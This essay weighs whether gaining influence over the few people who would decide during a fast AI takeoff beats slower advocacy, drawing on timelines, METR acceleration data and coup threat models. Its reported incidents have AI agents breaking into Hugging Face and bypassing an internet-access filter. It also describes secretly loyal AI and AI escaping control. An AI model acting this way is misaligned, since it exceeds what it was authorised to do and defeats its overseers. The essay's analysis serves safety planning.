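# Investing in influence over the few people who would decide during a fast AI takeoff

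## What the claim says and who makes it

Some people who work on AI risk, and some who campaign for animals, think that gaining influence over the few people who would be in charge during a fast AI takeoff now matters far more than any other kind of effort. In such a takeoff, AI would go from about human ability to far beyond it within months. Laws take years to pass and movements take decades to grow. If the takeoff comes first, on this view, the only efforts that will still matter are those that have already reached the people in charge, such as by shaping a belief they hold or placing an adviser they trust. Someone who accepts the argument might leave a public campaign for a job at an AI company, or spend a year writing an unsolicited emergency plan.

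### Timelines, takeoff and concentration

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *Timelines* means the time until such AI arrives. *Takeoff* is the period from AI that can do AI research unaided to AI far beyond human ability, and it is fast if it lasts months or less. A *concentrated transition* is a takeoff in which one or a few organisations control the most capable AI.

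A short timeline doesn't imply a fast takeoff, and a fast takeoff doesn't imply that few people control it. In one hypothetical case, a company's AI takes over all of the company's research in January 2031. By June the company's newest systems outdo every human expert, and they go on to remake industry, medicine and war, which makes the AI transformative. Measured from the end of 2026, the timeline is about four and a half years. The takeoff lasts five months, which is fast. If the same events happened in 2060, the timeline would be 29 years longer, but the takeoff would still last five months. The transition is concentrated if the company is alone at the front, but not if thirty rivals keep pace with it.

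Most writers on the subject use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they set the threshold for it differently. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of that by 2027 and 50% by 2034. The essay separately gives a 50% chance that AI would go from being able to do those jobs to actually doing half of them in less than ten years. Adoption and takeoff could move at different speeds. AI could advance rapidly inside one company while most offices carried on much as before, so slow adoption would not necessarily leave more time before a takeoff.

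A *frontier AI company* trains the most capable AI models of its day. The *deciding actors* are the people and organisations whose choices would determine how the most capable AI is built and used during takeoff. They might include a chief executive, a board, a president or a state governor. Much of the disagreement below is about who the deciding actors would be.

### The premises

Put as an argument, the claim has four premises:

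1. The transition is short: takeoff lasts months or less.
2. Few people control it.
3. Slower investments do not mature in time, or someone or something overrides them.
4. What the deciding actors believe, whom they trust and which plans they hold carries over into the transition and past it.

The conclusion is that a *durable investment*, meaning something done now that still has an effect during and after the transition, has to work by influencing the actors who decide.

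The third premise combines two claims: that an investment may not mature in time, and that it may be overridden later. Whether it matures in time depends more on timelines than on takeoff speed. A campaign that needs twenty years fails if transformative AI is three years off, even if the takeoff is slow. A finished investment can still lose its effect, as when a government takes over an AI company and drops the company's promises, or when new technology makes a hard-won farming rule irrelevant.

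The conclusion depends most on the fourth premise, which proponents argue for least. It requires a chief executive's sympathies in 2026 to survive new information and pressure from rivals, and quite possibly to still matter after the chief executive is dismissed. It also requires the deciding actors to keep their power to decide, because influence over humans is worth nothing once the AI escapes human control.

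People hold the conclusion in a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that *only* influence over the deciding actors lasts, and a single slow investment that came through intact would disprove it. The weak version is that such influence lasts better than most things. This is much easier to believe but much less useful for deciding what to do, because an investment's size matters as well as how much of its effect lasts. Suppose a campaign is worth 100 units today and keeps a tenth of its effect, while a friendship is worth 5 units and keeps all of it. The campaign is still worth twice as much afterward, so someone can fully accept the weak version and reasonably carry on with the campaign.

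### The case from animal advocacy

Animal advocates state the claim most clearly because their goals have nothing to do with AI as such. A person who wants to end factory farming has no prior reason to care who runs an AI company, so any reason to care has to come from the argument itself.

*AGI x Animal Welfare*, a short forum post, argues that AGI could arrive within the decade and be powerful enough to cause *value lock-in*, a state in which the values that guide the most powerful systems become very hard to change. The values of the people who shape the first such systems would then affect the whole future. The post counts fewer than 3,000 people working in the top AI companies and reports an impression that they give animal welfare little priority and show little concern for whether digital minds could be sentient. It therefore proposes targeted outreach to executives and staff at companies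 such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, to the wider US technology community, and to policymakers in major countries.

The post is labelled "very quickly written", and the haste shows in its second premise. Three thousand employees plus the American technology sector is a small group compared with the general public, but it is much larger than a handful of people. The post's argument also doesn't require a takeoff that lasts only months. It relies on lock-in where other versions of the argument rely on speed, and lock-in could also follow a slow transition.

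Other animal advocates start by asking who would control the technology. A few companies or governments might, or millions of users might, or the AI might answer to nobody, and animals would fare very differently in each case. These advocates think waiting is dangerous because whoever ends up in control may stop listening to outsiders. They advise spending less on educating the public and more on reaching likely decision-makers in places such as the San Francisco Bay Area and Beijing, so that someone sympathetic is present when they choose. A movement that had planned for 2100 would instead set goals for 2030. Advocates usually hedge by adding that good relations with AI companies would be useful even if AGI took decades, which is an argument for the weak version of the claim.

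A more sweeping form of the argument, which takes the third premise nearly to its strongest form, holds that the way transformative AI arrives will determine what happens to animals from then on, and that this could happen within ten years, before many current campaigns could produce results. On this view, every project should be judged by how it makes AI go better for animals. That includes projects that build skills and institutions, because if AI will campaign and draft policy better than people do, having many experienced campaigners will be of little use afterwards.

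Some of the advocates who go this far still think they can influence AI models without going through a few leaders. Models learn from what people publish, so a visible public record of opposition to factory farming might shape the values of later models whether or not any executive cares. If that works, the strong version of the claim is false, because the record is a lasting investment that doesn't depend on the few people who would decide. The usual reply is that a model's professed values come mostly from later training, in which the company rewards some answers over others, so those values still depend mostly on the people who set the company's training policy.

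### The case from AI safety

The fullest practical statement of the claim in AI safety is Nikola Jurkovic's *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024), which combined his own thoughts with those of about 50 participants in several small workshops he had led on short timelines. Jurkovic defined AGI as a system able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, and expected it by the end of 2027.

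The advice rests on a scenario in which humans still do most of the research through 2025 and 2026. From 2027 AI agents make up most of a leading company's effective workforce, and its managers mainly decide how to divide millions of agents among safety, products, military uses and further AI research. By the end of 2028 humans can contribute nothing technical, but they still make a few large choices, such as whether safety work gets 0.1% of the company's computing power or 25%, and who drafts the research plan that the agents follow. Jurkovic argues that if that person is confused about AI safety, the project may fail even if the agents behave well.

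He therefore lists the important players as company leaders, safety researchers, the US government, trailing companies, and bad actors who might steal the technology. He pointedly leaves out "the AI safety community". He includes outside researchers but expects them to become irrelevant once secrecy widens the gap between what the public and the companies know.

Three pieces of his advice match the forms of influence discussed in the rest of this debate. The first is to join the few places that will have leverage. He suggests that anyone who stays outside multiply the importance of their research by the probability that a company will use it, and a rough test is whether staff would share it on the company's internal chat. The second is to become someone important players consult: "Would they think to call you first when they have a question?" The third is to write default plans. He expected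 strong support for locking down the AI companies at some moment in 2025 or 2026, and feared that without a good draft available, people who lacked the relevant expertise would write the plan.

Jurkovic comes close to the strong version when he writes that only what must happen before AGI matters, since AGI can do the rest. But he also grants that some bets on long timelines are worthwhile, though he gives them less weight.

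In his story, the US government takes near-total control of the companies in late 2026, which now looks wrong. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that, around the end of that year, even ordinary rules would have had to get past a presidential veto, and Congress did not have the votes.

Jurkovic thinks the timeline has held up better. In November 2026 he added a note that his median date for AGI, assuming no deliberate slowdown, was again about the end of 2027. His main reason was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's central estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. Lorica (2026) points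 out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies.

The advice changed more than the date did. In 2024 the aim was mostly to be well placed when takeoff came, but by late 2026 it was to stop takeoff from being fast. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, tells people without technical skills to work on whatever could produce a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months, such as pressing the companies directly or lobbying the state of California. He recommends lobbying Washington only if an incident occurs about ten times as severe as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Preventing a fast takeoff would make the first premise false, and influence that achieved this would not need to last as long.

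In comments from the same period, Jurkovic still thinks it plausible that a few people will decide history over some days or weeks, mainly by finding ways for the leading US companies to slow down together. He expects a few advocates of caution, and a few people with a concrete proposal for upholding a slowdown, to have immense influence. Wiblin focuses on California's government. He argues that if timelines really are this short, it could matter more than any other government in the world, and any measure to delay AI-run AI research has to be in place within three to nine months. A legislature and a governor are a much larger and more public group than a company's leadership, and people can address them without knowing them personally.

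### Positions, trust and plans

*Positions* are jobs or board seats inside the organisations that would decide, such as frontier AI companies and government bodies. Some carry *control rights*, which are formal powers over an organisation such as board votes, shares or contractual vetoes. Proponents expect people who already hold positions to remain present throughout the transition. When a company shuts out outsiders for security reasons, a person already inside can still see what is going on and object or vote. Paul Christiano, for example, worked at OpenAI, then led safety at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains in AI capabilities within a year or two, so he also treats the first premise as a real possibility.

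*Trust* does not require holding a post. It should help an adviser's judgement reach a leader, because a leader with three days to decide cannot vet someone new and will call an adviser whose advice has been good before. *Access* means being able to reach a deciding actor, while *influence* means changing what that actor does. Someone who gets a polite reply from a chief executive every month but has never altered a decision has access but not influence. Outreach about animal welfare also belongs under this heading, since the people doing it hope that someone persuaded today will act on the belief later, when the persuader is no longer around.

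*Plans* can be used without the people who wrote them. A procedure for slowing down training, or for a government takeover that keeps the safety staff, can be written in advance and kept until somebody wants it. When it gets used depends on *political will*, meaning how much cost and delay a company or government will accept for safety, and on a *policy window*, a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political interest coincide. People who write such plans are betting that a window will open and that leaders will then use an existing plan.

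### The main doubts

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes that takeoff will be so fast, arguing that data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI fall far short of the forecasts. Many companies or governments might share control, or none might keep it. People who join an organisation to change it may gradually adopt its interests (*capture*), and leaders in a crisis may ignore both their old advisers and any plan prepared in advance. If animal advocates can lobby AI companies over values, so can every richer interest group. The cause itself may not suit the world after takeoff, and Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West advise animal advocates not to centre their long-run thinking on farmed animals. MacAskill and Taylor (2026), in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, question whether short timelines deserve the extra weight that many people give them. Mowshowitz,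 in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility, but calls it a bad plan to assume that the crucial events will happen that year and to have no fallback if they come later.

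## Checking whether the transition would be fast and in few hands

The claim's first two premises, that the transition will be short and that a few people will control it, are forecasts. Anyone who acts on the claim also has to guess who those people will be. A sudden transition would reduce the value of the slower work that people give up to seek this influence, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the reduction.

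### Discounting for obsolescence

In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West (2025) split the future into a roughly normal era, in which today's campaigns work much as expected, and a transformed era, in which AI has upended almost everything. They count everything a campaign achieves in the normal era, but count its effects after that only if there is a specific reason to think they would persist. They spent about three days on the review and call its conclusions tentative.

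Vaintrob and West's main example is the cage-free pledge, a food company's promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. In an earlier estimate of the cost-effectiveness of the animal charity Anima International in Poland, such pledges stayed relevant for a median of 37 years. When Vaintrob and West used a rough schedule that allows for AI, the median fell to 9 years. They don't strongly endorse the schedule, but they feel fairly strongly that advocates should apply some discount of this kind.

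The simplest version assumes a 10% chance each year that the world changes past recognition. The chance that a pledge still matters is then 90% after one year, 81% after two and 35% after ten. Adding these chances over all future years gives the expected years of relevance:

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

A programme whose effects start in year ten gets only the tail of that sum:

0.9¹⁰ + 0.9¹¹ + 0.9¹² + … = 0.9¹⁰ / 0.1 ≈ 3.5

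The wait reduces the programme's expected value by about 60%, even if everything goes to plan. Vaintrob and West suggest ignoring any benefit more than ten years away, a cruder rule that may also work.

A programme's expected years of impact depend heavily on the yearly discount rate. Vasco Grilo, who commented on the review, leaned towards a forecast of 20 years until AI can do all remote work, and thought a 3% discount was fine. That rate implies about 33 years of impact, and a programme that starts in year ten loses only about a quarter of them. A rate of 30%, which implies a slightly better than even chance of the change coming within two years, gives an expected 2.3 years of impact, and a programme that starts in year ten keeps about five weeks of that.

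The discount also reduces the value of the investments that proponents recommend. Suppose it takes six years to become a chief executive's trusted adviser. The chance that the world is still recognisable by then is 53% at the 10% rate and 12% at the 30% rate. People with very short timelines therefore have good reason to use the positions and friendships they already have, but much less reason to start a career to gain new ones.

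Vaintrob and West count most effects after the change as zero because what makes a campaign work may no longer exist. A pledge by McDonald's matters only while McDonald's exists, buys eggs and honors its old promises. They also think that uncertainty about a transformed world grows so fast that an intervention could as easily do harm as good. For example, if advocates taught an AI specific beliefs about what is good for farmed animals, the AI might keep farming going after it would otherwise have died out. Multiplying a tiny chance of success by enormous stakes doesn't help when we don't know whether the effect would be good or bad. *the future will be weirder than that*, a forum post, makes a similar point about politics. Its author sees no obvious mechanism by which the political forces of 2026 would still matter after AGI, and adds that nobody has yet managed to describe a post-AGI world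 in which current law still applies.

Lewis Bollard, in a comment on the review, thought zero was too low. He sorted the possible worlds of 2050 into six groups:

- no physical humans remain;
- people eat entirely different food;
- people eat similar food but no longer want McDonald's;
- the world changes radically but McDonald's survives;
- AGI turns out to matter about as much as the internet did;
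- AGI never arrives.

The pledge is irrelevant in the first three groups but could survive in the rest, and Bollard did not find the first three obviously more likely. West replied that even the normal-looking futures are probably stranger than they sound. Companies had already used a rise of about 40% in egg prices as an excuse to abandon their pledges, so robots that took over management would have an even better one. Michael Dickens, another commenter, gave the first group alone a probability of about 65%, mostly because he thought there was a 50% chance that everyone dies. Michael St Jules pointed out that if people survive, most will be the same people as now, with much the same tastes.

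Bollard's objection greatly affects the result. If a pledge that would last 37 years without AI survives in a quarter of the transformed futures, its expected relevance rises from 9 years to roughly 9 + ¼ × 28 = 16. Even a modest chance of survival therefore nearly doubles the value of a slow campaign, though a zero chance is a convenient default for someone who has no view.

The default also applies to influence over leaders. A chief executive's sympathy for animals is a product of the normal era, just as a cage-free pledge is, so an advocate who assumes the pledge will stop mattering needs a separate reason to think the sympathy will still matter. Vaintrob and West allow that rare opportunities with lasting effects may come up, particularly for people in unusual positions. They would look mostly at decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a law that requires a government to keep buying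 farm products whether or not anyone eats them.

### How fast progress is in late 2026

On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR compares views of takeoff by asking how quickly physical technology would improve if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, robots, materials and spacecraft. She measures this in years of progress, at the old human pace, per calendar year.

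On the fast view, AI research speeds itself up until AI is vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology barely changes during that time, then advances by centuries within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI progress speeds up only as robots and factories also take over the physical work of making AI, so the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all and think AI will only speed up research somewhat or keep it from stagnating.

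The speed of the takeoff affects whom to influence. In a fast takeoff, the important decisions would come while the world outside the AI companies still looked normal, so legislatures and the public would have little to react to. A slow takeoff would have visible effects well before it ended, giving them time to respond.

Whether AI takeoff would be fast depends on how much harder research gets as AI improves. Suppose each improvement in a company's AI doubles the speed of its research, and the first improvement takes 12 months. If every improvement needs the same amount of research, the next three take 6 months, 3 months and six weeks, and even an endless series would finish within 24 months. If each improvement needs twice as much research as the last, every one takes 12 months, because the extra speed only cancels the extra difficulty. Limited computing power could also slow the process,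 because even a million AI researchers would have to wait for their experiments to run. So evidence that AI has sped up research once isn't enough to show that a fast takeoff will follow.

**Time horizons.** The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's *time horizon*, which rates AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR pays skilled people to do a task and records how long they take, then has AI agents attempt it several times. It fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of around that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another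 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Until November 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update for which METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from earlier in 2026, found the same growth rate but forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. The November figure shows no sign of a slowdown so far. If the trend continued, in about 20 months models would be able to finish tasks that take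 a person a working year.

That extrapolation is weak evidence of how much of a researcher's job AI could take over. METR has mostly used self-contained software tasks that a computer can score, and it compares AI with people who are new to the project, who take longer than an experienced employee would. The 50% horizon is also a poor standard for unsupervised work, because AI fails half its attempts at tasks of that length. According to METR figures listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes.

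AI did worse on the tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness matters for takeoff because an AI doing AI research unaided has to decide which experiments are worth running. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, but it may take months to learn whether a new research direction is any good.

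**Research inside OpenAI.** Companies' records of their own work avoid some of the problems with artificial tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI concludes that people remain central to its research.

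Naam bases his case against a fast takeoff on such figures, and he thinks the gap between forecasts and real work widens every month. He is right that the gap is large. Completing half of METR's week-long tasks is very different from completing half of OpenAI's three-hour tasks, although some of the difference comes from METR's use of newcomers as its standard. But agents did better at four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than at two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could manage at a given success rate at least roughly doubled in seven months. METR's trend would have given nearly a fourfold rise. Naam has a good case that agents' performance on real research lags behind the benchmarks, but it is still improving at a pace that would matter within a few years.

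In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also reported finding no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

Two months later METR came close to finding one. Its staff had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, and its estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate came from benchmark scores that included unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave a wider overall range of 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. If both estimates are right, Anthropic would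 have reached only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

Much of the apparent conflict with Anthropic's September finding may arise because the analyses included different models. Anthropic's published estimates also rose in the autumn. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites speedups of at least 1.5 times from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from that for Haiku 5.5. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) METR's figure was higher because it added data from newer models that Anthropic had not released.

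The METR study has weaknesses that matter for anyone using it to justify a large bet. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the gain, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but defended the redactions as necessary to avoid giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR on whether anything will stop the acceleration, which determines whether takeoff is fast or slow. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but said that it had little confidence in this conclusion and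 that its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the study.

Staff impressions are even weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees put the productivity gain from their best internal model at about 12 times. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had put little effort into them, and because one person's faster coding doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

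METR shifted expert opinion. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

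Expert forecasts still differ by decades. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, as very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median expert date of 2050 for AGI, using a demanding definition and assuming that AGI arrives this century. None of these forecasts separates the date of arrival from the speed of takeoff.

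The 2026 evidence makes it hard to dismiss a fast takeoff. A company that makes two years' progress in one has probably begun to benefit from the feedback that a fast takeoff requires. But a pace that stayed at twice the earlier rate would not produce a takeoff within months. That would require the pace to keep rising after people stop choosing the experiments, and no published data cover that stage.

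### Whether a few people would control it

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, makes the most detailed case that AI could concentrate control in a few hands. They argue that anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders, and enough of the public to go along. Any of these people can refuse, and mass refusal has ended coups. AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that check.

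"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. First, a leader could replace people with AI that is openly loyal to that leader. For example, a head of state could automate the armed forces and instruct the systems to obey the presidency even against the law. Second, someone inside an AI company could build in a *secret loyalty*, so that the AI appears to serve everyone until it can act for one person. If that AI helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and the loyalty could also spread to the many government and military systems that others build with it. Third, a small group could keep exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to plan, hack or design weapons at a level nobody else could match.

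Company leaders, heads of state and military officials, possibly working together, are best placed to take these routes. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar offer this as a warning, and most of their recommendations would spread control out: rules that forbid AI from helping with a coup, outside checks for secret loyalties, and access to the best systems for several independent bodies. If governments and companies adopted these measures, the second premise would become less likely. Someone who worries about concentration of power might therefore do more good by working to prevent it than by befriending the people who would benefit from it.

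No AI company has held a secure lead so far. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the lead among models changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. It also found that open models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run, trail the best closed ones by a short time. If an advocate had befriended the head of the leading company at the start of 2024, that company would not have been in the lead for much of the next two years.

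These figures describe a period of moderate speed, and a short lead would matter much more in a fast takeoff. Suppose one company is two months ahead of its nearest rival when its AI takes over the research and makes it ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made as much progress as it would have in 20 months at the old pace. If research were only twice as fast, that figure would be four months. Cotra gives a more extreme example, in which a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons.

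Public rankings can also miss models that a company hasn't released. METR described three internal Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026, and those models accounted for the largest speedups. If each company holds back its best work, outsiders can't easily tell which one is ahead. Open models may not spread control very far, because someone who downloads one still needs enormous computing power to run the millions of copies that a large company could.

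A close race doesn't imply wide control. If the lead changed seventeen times among a handful of companies, the decisions would still rest with a handful of leadership teams, most of them subject to American law. *AI-Enabled Coups* focuses mainly on one small group, whereas the claim about influence requires only that the group be small enough to reach. Five chief executives who watch each other closely would satisfy the second premise, but persuading one of them might achieve little because the other four could carry on.

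Governments outside the United States have more power here than most versions of the claim imply. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, Davidson expects that US companies will develop superintelligence and that it will run under US jurisdiction. But he argues that countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could bargain for access to it. Some supply chips or chipmaking equipment and could threaten to sell to China instead. These countries could also host data centres, buy stakes in AI companies, offer or withdraw military support, and demand a means of disabling American data centres if the United States broke its side of the deal.

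One reader replied that encouraging middle powers to play the two sides against each other could produce chaos at an already dangerous time. Another doubted that countries are the right unit to consider. If AI improves faster than people can react, this reader argued, control goes either to the AI or to the group it obeys, and hardly anyone is trying to build an AI that is loyal to all Americans and nobody else. That objection has force if the takeoff lasts weeks, but over several years, a country that makes an essential part of every AI chip would be hard to ignore.

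### Who the deciding actors would be

Someone confident that few people will decide may still pick the wrong people. The candidates hold quite different powers, and each depends on others to use those powers.

| Candidate | What they could do | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives of AI companies | Start, pause or release a model; divide computing power between safety and faster progress | Dismissal, government orders, refusal by staff |
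| Company boards | Appoint and dismiss the chief executive | Dependence on management for information |
| Key technical and security staff | Run the training; see test results first; detect or insert hidden loyalties | Dismissal, or replacement by AI |
| Heads of state | Command the armed forces; veto laws; try to take control of a company | Courts, legislatures, officials who refuse |
| Security officials | Restrict who may know about the work; brief the head of state | Dismissal by the head of state |
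| Foreign leaders | Withhold chips and equipment; host or threaten data centres; back a rival | Their own need for access to the best AI |

Each person's power over these decisions would change during a takeoff. Technical staff have a lot of influence while a company can't train a model without them, but they lose most of it once AI does their jobs. A head of state may pay little attention to AI research until it becomes an obvious matter of national security, and then take the decision away from the company. The value of investing in influence over any one person therefore depends partly on when the important decisions are made.

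Simulations offer some evidence about how such people might behave. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI, four teams play two states and two multinational technology companies. Each turn, every team divides its research effort among technologies and chooses up to two policy actions, without knowing the other teams' choices. A facilitator then works out the results. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects the impressions of three senior facilitators from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

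States and companies both mattered in these games. The facilitators saw them struggle to reconcile their interests, and saw international agreements emerge and then come under strain. Cybersecurity was critical to who could develop what, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. If real events went the same way, a company's leader would rarely settle the outcome alone, and an adviser who knew only the company would miss the states' side of the negotiation.

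The game can't show that outsiders are powerless or test whether control would be concentrated, because its rules give every decision to the four teams. The limit of two policy actions may be its most useful feature for someone planning to influence a leader. Gruetzemacher and colleagues included it to make attention scarce, and a chief executive or president would also have little attention to spare in a real crisis. An adviser with a sound proposal on animal welfare or AI safety would be competing with others for one of the very few actions the leader could take.

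The decisions of 2026 are better evidence because the stakes were real. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

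A second OpenAI pause followed in September, after an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI stopped that training run and paused its other training and tool use for its most capable models. Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

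In each case the company made the decision about its own models, while Donald Trump opposed a slowdown. This supports the view that company leaders decide for now. A person who wanted GPT-6.1 Astra held back in September 2026 would have done better to know someone at OpenAI than in the White House. But the reports attribute the decisions to the companies, so it is unclear how much the chief executive, the board and the safety staff each contributed.

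These pauses followed an intrusion at another company and a failed safety test, and nobody had to persuade a reluctant leader with an argument about values first. The people who designed the tests, watched the agents and reported the failures may therefore have had more effect than anyone with direct access to the chief executive. But their influence depended on the company taking the results seriously, and a sympathetic leader can help with that.

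The pauses also show how little one company controls. OpenAI could pause only its own training, not Anthropic's or Google's, and with the lead changing every seven weeks or so, it would probably have fallen behind during a long pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. The head of a frontier AI company can decide what that company does next week, but slowing the takeoff would require several of these people to agree, and perhaps a government to enforce the agreement.

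### A checklist before making the bet

1. Choose a yearly probability that the world changes past recognition, and use it to add up the expected years of benefit from both the slow project and the attempt at influence. Include the time it takes to gain the influence.
2. Estimate the length of takeoff separately from its date. Evidence that AI can choose good research directions, or that research keeps accelerating without human help, should move the estimate more than another high benchmark score.
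3. Estimate the leader's advantage over its nearest rival in months, and multiply it by how much faster research would go during takeoff. A small result means that persuading one company won't be enough.
4. Name the person, the decision and the power that person would use. Then name whoever could overrule or replace them.
5. Give a specific reason why the belief, relationship or plan would still matter after the transition. Without one, count only the benefits that come before it.

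## Working inside an AI company

Someone who takes a job at a frontier AI company gets close to the people who would decide without having to befriend them. Employees learn things that outsiders learn late or never, and they can start useful work without asking permission. They also have a say in some of the company's decisions and can act together with colleagues, for example by signing a letter or threatening to leave.

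A takeoff would affect some of an employee's sources of influence more than others. Employees know only what the company lets them see, and their threat to leave works only while they would be hard to replace. Seniority matters too, since a junior engineer can sign a letter but can rarely change a budget.

### Ten worried employees

In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers what ten worried employees could achieve at an AI company in a hurry. The company's leaders mention AI risk now and then but, unlike the ten employees, don't take seriously the risk of *misalignment*, in which an AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Shlegeris contrasts this company with a very cautious one, which would want less than a 1% chance of its AI escaping during the first year of use. He thinks competition will probably keep companies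 from being that careful.

As at many start-ups, people at this company can act without asking for much permission, so the ten have a fair amount of freedom. But they have very little political capital, and the company will tolerate them only while that is less trouble than firing them. Whatever they do has to use few resources. It can be complicated for their own team, but it can't make anyone else's work harder, because the people it slowed down would get it removed.

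Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially. They could put modest safety measures in place, do research towards an AI that people could trust with more of the work, or collect evidence of danger that might make the company more willing to act. Collecting evidence may be the hardest to do without the company interfering. One commenter warned that an irresponsible company might block publication or stop the research, though it might also distrust the same findings if they came from outside.

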